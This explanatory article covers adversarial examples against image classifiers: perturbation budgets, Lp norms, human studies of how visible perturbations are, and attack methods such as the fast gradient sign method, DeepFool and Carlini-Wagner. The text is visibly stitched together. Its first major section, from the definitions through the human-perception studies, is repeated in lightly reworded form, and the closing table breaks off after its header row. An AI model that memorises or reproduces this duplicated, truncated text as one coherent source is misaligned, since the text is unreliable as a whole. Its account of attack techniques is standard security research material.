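# Imperceptibility and transferability in adversarial examples: why black-box perturbations tend to be visible

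## Attack settings, perturbation budgets and measures of visibility

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an image classifier, which assigns each image one label from a fixed list, correctly labels a photograph of a giant panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern of coloured noise, called the *perturbation*. A person still sees the same photograph of a panda, but the classifier now returns an unrelated label. Spammers did something similar to email filters in the early 2000s by padding messages with innocuous words. Around 2013, research groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy separately showed that small, computed perturbations cause errors in learned models, including deep neural networks.

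The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on what they know about the model. An attacker who has the model's parameters can often fool it with a change nobody would see. Fooling an unknown model with an example made on a different one usually takes a larger change, often a visible one. This difference is hard to explain, partly because researchers use several measures of visibility that give conflicting results.

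Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions. For a classifier F, an original image x of class c, and an altered image x̂:

F(x) = c,  F(x̂) ≠ c,  D(x, x̂) ≤ ε

In an adversarial example, the model classifies the original image correctly but misclassifies the altered one, and the distance D between the two images is at most ε, the attack's *budget*. Anyone with the model can check the first two conditions. Most of the confusion about visibility starts with using the third as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

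### What the attacker can reach

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full access to the *target model*, the one they want to fool. They can compute its gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel value to raise the model's error, and how quickly the error rises. They then perturb the image in those directions.

A *black-box attack* works without that access. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's numerical score for each label, while in a decision-based attack they see only the winning label. Both are *query attacks*, in which the attacker submits an image, uses the response to adjust the perturbation and tries again, often thousands of times. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker gets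 no response from the target. They compute the perturbation on their own *surrogate model* and apply the finished example unchanged to the target. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason this worries people who run real systems, which is that the target's operator never sees a series of unusual queries to flag.

The term "black-box" covers two different settings. A query attacker can keep reducing the perturbation for as long as the target answers, while a transfer attacker gets one attempt with no feedback. The claim that black-box perturbations tend to be visible mainly concerns transfer attacks, which Zhao and colleagues say normally require larger perturbations than white-box attacks. Some of the human tests below suggest that the evidence does not support extending the claim to every black-box attack.

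Researchers score all of these attacks by *success rate*, the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is considerably harder, especially by transfer.

### Norms and budgets

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is, to a computer, a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255: one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, and a *norm* boils that list down to a single size. The general formula for the Lp norm of the difference between two images is

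‖x − x̂‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, it becomes the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one value. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, explains that the "L0 norm" counts how many pixels changed, though it does not strictly fit the formula.

In a grey image of four pixels, adding 8 to every pixel gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 8²) = 16. Adding 16 to a single pixel gives an L∞ norm of 16 and the same L2 norm. The single-pixel change is therefore twice as big under L∞, but a quarter as big under L0, which counts changed pixels. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

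Most work in this field uses the L∞ norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a set of lecture slides (Goodfellow, 2018), argues for it as a way to preserve an image's content. Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of images showing different digits in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits. One 7 and one 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2 norm. Noise can exceed that distance and still leave a digit readable. For example, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noisy 7 would therefore also allow the 7 to be changed into a 9. L∞ avoids this problem because the same 7 and 9 differ by 0.996 at some pixel, which is nearly the full range. A modest L∞ budget is therefore decent assurance that the attacker has not swapped one digit for another, but this argument has little bearing on whether a viewer would notice the change.

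Transfer studies usually use a budget of 16/255, which both Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues adopt as common practice. Tests of white-box robustness use smaller budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) gives 8/255 as the typical figure, and 4/255 is common for larger photographs. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to about 6% of the distance from black to white, while 4/255 allows about 1.6%.

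White-box and transfer papers both describe their perturbations as "imperceptible", but the word can refer to budgets that differ by a factor of four or more, so it is not a sound basis for comparing the two. The glossary in Wang and colleagues defines an adversarial example as typically the product of an "imperceptible" perturbation, and their experiments use a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues describe their L∞ constraint, also 16/255, as the usual way to keep perturbations imperceptible, though they criticise the field for relying on that one number. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) concerns perturbations that people add to their own photographs so that an image generator cannot learn their face. Its researchers kept to 4/255 on the ground that larger budgets leave noise a person can easily detect, although earlier work on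 the same kind of protection had gone as high as 32/255.

### Why a norm is a poor guide to what people see

Hardly anyone notices when a photograph is shifted sideways by a pixel or two or rotated very slightly, but the norms of the change are large because nearly every pixel takes a value that used to belong to its neighbour. Sharif and colleagues give figures for two 32 × 32 pixel images, a dog and a horse, that fooled a classifier after a small rotation and shift. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while the norm stays small. The norm doesn't reflect the importance of those edges because, unlike a person, it gives every pixel equal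 weight.

A small norm is therefore not necessary for two images to look alike, and Sharif and colleagues set out to show that it is not sufficient either. They recruited 399 people online and asked them to choose which of ten labels described each image. Separate groups saw unaltered images, images altered to fool only a model, and images altered to fool people too, within about the same distance of the originals. The L0 study used MNIST digits, some of which a team member edited by hand. The other two studies used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles.

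| Norm and distance | Unaltered: correct answers | Altered to fool a model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The right-hand column shows the main result. At a distance that earlier papers had treated as safe, or close to it, people could not say what they were looking at. In the L∞ row, even the ordinary attack, which the researchers had tuned to be less conspicuous, reduced people's accuracy by 12 points. (An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5/255, well above the customary budgets, and the images are very small.) Sharif and colleagues claim only that the norm would permit visible adversarial examples, not that published ones are visible. Their test is also lenient on the attacker, because a person can easily notice that an image is damaged and still name the animal in it.

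*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a more direct experiment. Participants started from an original image and changed it in one direction until they could just see a difference, then did the same in another direction. The two stopping points had different L2 norms, whereas they would have been equal if people judged difference by L2 norm. The same reasoning also counted against the L0, L1 and L∞ norms.

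A perturbation budget in fractions of 255 doesn't account for image texture, the scale of the noise or viewing conditions, all of which affect visibility. Texture hides noise, so a change of 8 levels disappears in grass or fur but shows up as grain on a clear sky. Scale matters because the eye is most sensitive to patterns of a few light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field and much less sensitive to very fine ones. On an ordinary desktop monitor at arm's length, about 40 pixels fill one degree. Noise that flips from pixel to pixel then has 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see, while blotches 8 pixels wide have 2.5, which is close to where the eye is most sensitive, even though both can have identical L∞ and L2 norms. Halving the viewing distance or doubling the size of the image lowers the fine noise to 10 cycles per degree and makes it easier to see.

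Visibility also depends on whether the viewer can compare the altered image with the original. When the two are side by side, a slight change of tint or grain reveals the alteration. Someone who sees only the altered image has to decide whether the grain came from an attacker, a cheap camera or heavy compression. Side-by-side tests are therefore stricter than single-image tests, and often stricter than what an attacker faces in practice, because a content moderator normally sees only the altered image.

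### Metrics that try to do better

Researchers often report image-quality scores alongside the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues use PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and a measure of colour difference, and find that attacks with the same L∞ budget differ widely on these scores and in a user study.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared change, expressed on a logarithmic scale in decibels. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. If every pixel value changes by 4, the PSNR is about 36 decibels; if every value changes by 8, it is about 30, and by 16, about 24. For images of a fixed size, PSNR depends only on the L2 norm of the change, so it is misleading in the same cases.

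SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical images. It can fall sharply after a small shift yet stay high after some large changes of content. Sharif and colleagues computed an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly rotated copy. They got 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in, which was higher than the 0.87 between the same portrait and a copy with uniform noise added.

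LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more alike. On many ordinary distortions, LPIPS agrees with human judgements better than pixel-by-pixel measures do. But because it relies on a neural network, a perturbation designed to disturb neural networks may change the score out of proportion to what a person sees.

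FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. It summarises each set by the mean and covariance of features from one network, Inception, and measures the distance between the two summaries. FID can be low even when a few images are obviously damaged, and it cannot be used to determine whether a viewer would notice the perturbation in a given image.

### What people notice

Visibility can also be measured by asking people. Few such tests exist, and their designs differ enough that their results are hard to compare.

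*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which concerns models that locate people's joints in photographs, reports a study in which 36 participants each compared 31 pairs of original and altered images side by side. They gave a score of 1 if the two images looked the same or similar, 2 if the difference was perceptible but not annoying, and 3 if it was perceptible and annoying. The average score was below 2 for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 (out of 255), and above 2.5 for budgets of 16 and 32. More than half the ratings at 16, the customary budget for transfer attacks, must therefore have been 3. A standard iterative attack did strong damage to every model in the study at a budget of 8.

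Redgrave and Czajka showed single images instead. They recruited 330 people and first gave them examples of a clean image, a heavily perturbed one (8/255) and a barely perturbed one (1/255). Each participant then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten photographs of birds in five versions each (clean, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). Participants mostly missed the perturbation at 1/255 and 2/255, but a majority spotted it at 4/255 and more than 80% did at 8/255. Robustness tests use 8/255 by default, but Redgrave and Czajka conclude that examples at this level may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. The detection rates are probably higher than they would be for someone scrolling past one image, because participants knew what to look for and could compare versions of the same bird at different strengths.

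*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports less visible perturbations at small budgets, based on the researchers' inspection of their own protected images. They found it hard to observe any change at 4/255, but above 8/255 the perturbation became more pronounced and could be seen when they zoomed in. Their inspection is weaker evidence than the answers of 330 strangers, and it involved a different attack method and different pictures. Together, the tests put the point where attentive viewers start to notice perturbations somewhere around 4/255 to 8/255, which is below 16/255.

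## Attack settings, perturbation budgets and measures of visibility

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an image classifier, a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, correctly labels a photograph of a giant panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern of coloured noise, called the *perturbation*. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier now returns an unrelated label. Spammers used a similar method against email filters in the early 2000s, when they padded messages with innocuous words. Around 2013, research groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy separately showed that small, computed perturbations cause errors in learned models, including deep neural networks.

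How small the perturbation can be depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the model's parameters can often fool it with a change nobody would see. Fooling an unknown model with an example made on a different one usually takes a larger change, often a visible one. This difference is hard to explain, partly because researchers measure visibility in several ways that give conflicting results.

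Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions. For a classifier F, an original image x of class c, and an altered image x̂:

F(x) = c,  F(x̂) ≠ c,  D(x, x̂) ≤ ε

In an adversarial example, the model classifies the original image correctly but misclassifies the altered one, and the distance D between the two images is at most ε, the attack's *budget*. Anyone with the model can check the first two conditions. Most of the confusion starts with the third, which has to stand in for "a person would not notice the change".

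### What the attacker can reach

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full access to the *target model*, the one they want to fool. They can compute its gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the model's error, and how steeply. The attacker then perturbs the image in the directions that increase the error.

A *black-box attack* works without that access. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's numerical score for each label, while in a decision-based attack they see only the top label. Both are *query attacks*, in which the attacker submits an image, uses the answer to adjust the perturbation and tries again, often thousands of times. In a *transfer attack*,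 the attacker gets no answer from the target. They compute the perturbation on a *surrogate model*, which they hold themselves, and apply the finished example unchanged to the target. The target's operator therefore has no series of unusual queries to flag, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, give as a reason transfer matters for real systems.

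"Black-box" covers two settings. A query attacker can keep reducing the perturbation as long as the target model returns outputs, while a transfer attacker has a single attempt and no feedback from the target. The claim that black-box perturbations tend to be visible mainly concerns transfer attacks, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, normally require larger perturbations than white-box attacks do.

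Researchers score all of these attacks by *success rate*, the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is considerably harder.

### Norms and budgets

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is, to a computer, a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255: one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, and a *norm* boils that list down to a single size. The general formula for the Lp norm of the difference between two images is

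‖x − x̂‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is Euclidean distance. As p approaches infinity, it becomes the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one value. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* also lists L0, which counts how many pixels changed and does not strictly fit the formula.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels, each with the value 100. One perturbation adds 8 to every pixel, so its L∞ norm is 8 and its L2 norm is √(4 × 8²) = 16. Another adds 16 to a single pixel, so both norms are 16. The two perturbations are the same size by L2, but the single-pixel change is twice as big by L∞ and a quarter as big by L0, which counts the pixels changed. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

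Most work in this field uses L∞. In his lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues for it mainly as a way to preserve an image's content, not to keep changes invisible. He looked for the closest pairs of images showing different digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2 norm. Noise can exceed that distance and still leave a digit readable. For example, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4. An L2 budget large enough to allow this noise would therefore also allow an attacker to change the 7 into the 9. A modest L∞ budget would prevent that change, because the two images differ by 0.996 at some pixel, nearly the full range. Such a budget is decent assurance that the attacker has not swapped one digit for another, but it does not establish whether a viewer would notice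 the perturbation.

Transfer studies usually set the perturbation budget at 16/255, which both Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues adopt as common practice. White-box robustness tests use smaller budgets. The typical figure is 8/255 according to Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, and 4/255 is common for larger photographs. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to about 6% of the distance from black to white, compared with about 1.6% at 4/255.

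White-box and transfer papers both describe their perturbations as "imperceptible". Wang and colleagues' glossary defines an adversarial example as typically the product of an "imperceptible" perturbation, and their experiments use a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues describe their L∞ constraint, also 16/255, as the usual way to keep perturbations imperceptible, though they criticise the field for relying on that one number. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) studies perturbations that people add to their own photographs so that an image generator cannot learn their face. It keeps to 4/255, on the ground that larger budgets leave noise a person can easily detect. Earlier work on the same kind of protection had gone as high as 32/255. A comparison that relies on the word "imperceptible" may therefore match a white-box perturbation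 with a transfer perturbation four times its size.

### Why a norm is a poor guide to what people see

Hardly anyone notices when a photograph is shifted sideways by a pixel or two or rotated very slightly, but the norms of the change are large because nearly every pixel takes a value that used to belong to its neighbour. Sharif and colleagues give figures for two 32 × 32 images, a dog and a horse, that fooled a classifier after a small rotation or shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. The opposite failure also occurs, because a norm gives every pixel equal weight and people do not. One complaint in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) is that removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while the norm stays small.

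A small norm is therefore not necessary for two images to look alike, and Sharif and colleagues set out to show that it is not sufficient either. They asked 399 people, recruited online, to choose which of ten labels described each image. Separate groups saw unaltered images, images altered to fool only a model, and images altered, within about the same distance, to fool people too. The L0 study used MNIST digits, some of which a team member edited by hand. The other two studies used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles.

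| Norm and distance | Unaltered: correct answers | Altered to fool a model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The right-hand column shows the main result, that at a fixed distance, whether people can still recognize the image depends on where the changes are. In the L∞ row, even the ordinary attack, which the researchers had adjusted to be less conspicuous, lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. (An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5/255, well above the usual budgets, and the images are very small.) Sharif and colleagues claim only that the norm would permit visible adversarial examples, not that published ones are visible. Their test can also miss visible changes, because a person can easily notice that an image is damaged and still name the animal in it.

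*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a more direct experiment. Participants started from an original image and moved along one direction of change until they could just tell the difference, then did the same along another direction. If people judged difference by the L2 norm, the two changes would have had equal L2 norms, but they did not. The experiment was also evidence against the L0, L1 and L∞ norms.

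A perturbation budget in fractions of 255 doesn't account for image texture, pattern scale or viewing distance, all of which affect visibility. Texture hides noise, so a change of 8 levels that disappears in grass or fur shows up as grain on a clear sky. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of a few light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field and much less sensitive to very fine ones. On an ordinary desktop monitor at arm's length, roughly 40 pixels fill one degree. Noise that flips from pixel to pixel then has 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see, while blotches 8 pixels wide have 2.5, which is close to the eye's peak sensitivity. Both can have identical L∞ and L2 norms. Halving the viewing distance or doubling the image size lowers the fine noise to 10 cycles per degree and makes it easier to see.

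Visibility also depends on whether the viewer can see the original image. In a side-by-side comparison, a slight change in tint or grain reveals the alteration. Someone who sees only the altered image has to decide whether the grain came from an attacker, a cheap camera or heavy compression. Content moderators normally see only the altered image, so a side-by-side test is often stricter than the inspection an attack actually faces.

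### Metrics that try to do better

Some researchers report image-quality scores alongside the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues use PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and a measure of colour difference, and find that attacks with the same L∞ budget differ widely on these scores and in a user study.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared change, expressed in decibels on a logarithmic scale. A higher PSNR means the perturbed image is closer to the original. On a 0–255 scale, changing every pixel value by 4 gives a PSNR of about 36 decibels, changing it by 8 gives about 30, and changing it by 16 gives about 24. For images of a fixed size, PSNR depends only on the L2 norm of the perturbation, so it is misleading in the same cases as L2.

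SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical images. It falls too much for small shifts and too little for some large changes of content. Sharif and colleagues computed an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy. They also found that a portrait scored higher against a version with another actor's face swapped in (0.95) than against a version with uniform noise added (0.87).

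LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more alike. On many ordinary distortions, LPIPS matches human judgements better than pixel-based measures do. But because it relies on a neural network, a perturbation built to disturb such networks may change the score out of proportion to the visible change in the image.

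Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features from the Inception network, then measures the distance between the two summaries. A set can have a low FID even if a few of its images are obviously damaged, and the score cannot be used to judge whether a particular image would look unaltered.

### What people notice

Another way to measure visibility is to ask people whether they can see the perturbation. There are too few of these tests, and their designs differ enough that their results are hard to compare.

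In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which studies models that locate people's joints in photographs, 36 participants rated 31 pairs of images, each showing the original and the altered version side by side. A score of 1 meant that the two looked the same or similar, 2 that the difference was perceptible but not annoying, and 3 that it was perceptible and annoying. The average score was below 2 for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 (out of 255) and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. An average above 2.5 on this scale means that more than half the ratings were 3, and this was the case at the customary budget for transfer attacks. A standard iterative attack already did strong damage to every model in the study at a budget of 8.

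Redgrave and Czajka showed single images instead. They recruited 330 people and first gave them examples of clean images, a heavily perturbed one (8/255) and a barely perturbed one (1/255). Each participant then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten photographs of birds, each shown clean and at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the perturbation at the two lowest levels, but a majority spotted it at 4/255 and more than 80% did at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that examples at 8/255, a default budget in robustness tests, may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. The detection rates are probably higher than they would be for someone scrolling past one image, because participants knew what to look for and saw each photograph several times at different strengths, which let them compare versions.

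*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports less visible changes at small budgets, based on an inspection of its own protected images. Changes were hard to see at 4/255 and more pronounced above 8/255, though the paper mentions zooming in to see them. This is weaker evidence than the answers of 330 strangers because the people inspecting the images had also made them, and the two sets of results come from different methods and images. For attentive viewers, the visibility threshold seems to be somewhere around 4/255 to 8/255, depending on the image, and 16/255 is above it.

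Viewing time also affects visibility. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), subjects saw two images in succession, each for a tenth of a second, and had to detect perturbations that the researchers designed to disturb recording sites in the brain's visual cortex. At a perturbation size of 1 on the study's scale, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study mixed clean and perturbed images evenly, so the researchers could also count false alarms. A detection rate is hard to interpret without them, because a viewer who calls every image altered detects 100% of attacks.

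That caution applies to *Hide and Seek* (2022), which compared kinds of attack rather than budgets. Across three experiments, with and without clean images for reference, people detected adversarial noise spread over the whole image at average rates between 49% and 61%. They detected whole-image noise used as a backdoor trigger (a pattern an attacker plants in training data so that the model later reacts to it) far more often, at 89% to 92%. Image size and quality also affected what people noticed, although the numerical scores were highly consistent across the six datasets.

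Even in the white-box setting, the visibility of a perturbation depends on what the attacker requires of it. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) starts from the observation that attacks produce visible artefacts when they have to work reliably against robust networks. Its 35-person study used attacks on Inception v3 that had to produce a chosen wrong label with 99% certainty on all 80 images.

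The most detailed human data on black-box attacks concern queries, and come from Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They ran four query attacks against a face-recognition model and surveyed 110 workers per attack, 11 to each image. Workers first saw a very conspicuous example, then judged ten faces as altered or unaltered, with a "could not tell" option, and the majority verdict on each image counted. All the altered faces came from successful attacks. At a budget setting of 20, on a scale that does not convert to fractions of 255, the results were:

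| Attack | Success rate | Correct human verdicts | Average L2 norm | Average DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.8% | 60% | 5.9 | 0.025 |
| Bandits | 99.8% | 54% | 6.7 | 0.033 |
| Square | 99.8% | 97% | 15.0 | 0.059 |
| SimBA | 97.8% | 59% | 4.8 | 0.016 |

DSSIM inverts SSIM, so a higher value means the images differ more. It rose almost in step with the L2 norm and added little information, and neither measure matched what people saw. Square at a setting of 12 had the same average DSSIM as Bandits at 20, yet workers judged 71% of the Square images correctly and 54% of the Bandits images. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues attributed Square's visibility partly to the fact that it uses the whole perturbation budget on every image, while some other attacks stop as soon as the model makes an error. They also noticed that perturbations were more visible on brightly lit faces with a lot of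 bare skin, which fits what is known about smooth surfaces.

They conclude that no attack reached 100% success while escaping detection. That is true, but the Bandits row comes very close. The attack failed on just 0.2% of faces, and its 54%, based on only 100 images, is within sampling error of the 50% expected by chance.

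## Why a perturbation computed on a known model can be tiny

Viewers begin to notice perturbations at around 4/255 to 8/255. An attacker who has the parameters of an ordinary image classifier can usually change the label it assigns with a much smaller perturbation, often under one level (1/255) per pixel value. The geometry is easiest to follow in a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total.

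### The shortest way across the boundary

The score for an image x is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Images with a score of zero form a flat *decision boundary* between the two labels. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so the perturbed image reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x).

Many perturbations meet that condition. Since w·r equals ‖w‖ ‖r‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists, the shortest one runs straight along the weights:

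r* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,  with length ‖r*‖ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

For a linear classifier, the length of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is the *margin* |f(x)| divided by the norm of the weights. Suppose the classifier gives a two-pixel image a score of 10, with weights of 3 and 4 on the pixels. The weights have norm 5, so the boundary is 2 away, and the attacker reaches it by lowering the pixels by 1.2 and 1.6. Changing only the first pixel would require lowering it by 3.33.

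An L∞ budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, so in the two-pixel example ε has to be 10/7, or about 1.43.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why the perturbation can be so small. If an image has n values and the model's weights have average magnitude m, changing each value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases the score by εmn. This increase grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε.

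A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If a linear model gives each value a weight of magnitude 0.001, moving every value by one level (1/255) in the right direction shifts the score by about 0.59. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the typical shift would be about 0.0015, or 388 times smaller, because most of the changes would cancel. Training on random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained on clean digits.

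An L2 distance can also seem large even when the visible change is small. On a 0 to 1 scale, an L2 distance of 0.5 in the same photograph is a root-mean-square change of 0.5/√150,528 per value, or about 0.33/255. An ordinary image file cannot store a third of a level, but changing 11% of the values by one level each gives the same distance.

The number of values is only part of the explanation. Adding pixels can also raise the score of the unaltered image, in which case the margin the attacker must overcome grows along with the effect of a small change to every value. Measurements in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) are consistent with this. Forcing a randomly chosen wrong label took an average L∞ change of about 41/255 on MNIST digits, 3.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5/255 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The change shrank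 as images got larger, but not in proportion. The ImageNet images had 87 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 images, yet the change was only about half as big.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

A neural network has no single list of weights for the whole image. It does have a gradient at each image, which an attacker can use as w over a short distance. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss J, a measure of the model's error:

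η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes the well-known panda image, in which the perturbation changed each pixel value by about one of 256 levels. The paper's fast gradient sign method is exact on a linear model, meaning that it finds the most damaging perturbation for a given limit ε on the change to each pixel. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them when they were perturbed at ε = 0.25, which adds obvious grey noise but leaves the digits readable.

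Researchers disagree about how closely deep networks behave like linear models. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner tracked the target label's score along the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a curve with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. The stronger attacks recompute the gradient at each step, so it only needs to be accurate over one short step.

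### Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish between finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label and doing as much damage as possible with a perturbation of limited size. They describe the first problem as harder, because it is easy to clip a perturbation to a size limit, but there is no similarly simple way to move an image to the nearest point where the model is wrong.

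DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*, applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. At the current image, compute the gap between the current label's score and each other label's score, along with the gradient of each gap.
2. Divide each gap by the norm of its gradient. This estimates the distance to each boundary as if it were flat.
3. Take the shortest step to the nearest one.
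4. Repeat until the label changes, then lengthen the whole perturbation by 2% so that it ends up just past the boundary.

DeepFool usually took fewer than three iterations to fool a network. For ImageNet classifiers, its perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's L2 norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, at the smallest ε that fooled each network on 90% of images, needed perturbations 13 and 25 times as large, respectively.

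DeepFool often finds a perturbation larger than the true minimum. The smallest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, as in the linear case. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the perpendicular on a CIFAR-10 network and found it was only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. Adding a correction after each DeepFool run to turn the perturbation towards the perpendicular raised the cosine to 0.72. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the corrected method cut the median L2 distance from 0.31 to 0.09. Three other attacks reached 0.10 on the same network, so 0.09 is probably close to the true minimum.

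Carlini and Wagner turned the search into a single quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

Here δ is the perturbation, and g is zero or less exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants. In the L2 attack, the first term is squared. In the preferred version, g is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the wanted one. A further setting controls how confident the model must be in the wrong label, which matters for transfer, but it is left at zero here. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack searches for a good value for each image. It also rounds the results to whole pixel levels and repairs any adversarial example that the rounding has broken.

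The table gives L2 distances on a 0 to 1 scale for two standard ImageNet models. The Inception v3 figures are averages from Carlini and Wagner, and the ResNet-50 figure is the median from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. The last column spreads each distance evenly over the image, assuming the usual 224 × 224 input for ResNet-50.

| Model | Label the attacker wants | L2 distance | Root-mean-square change per value |
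|---|---|---|---|
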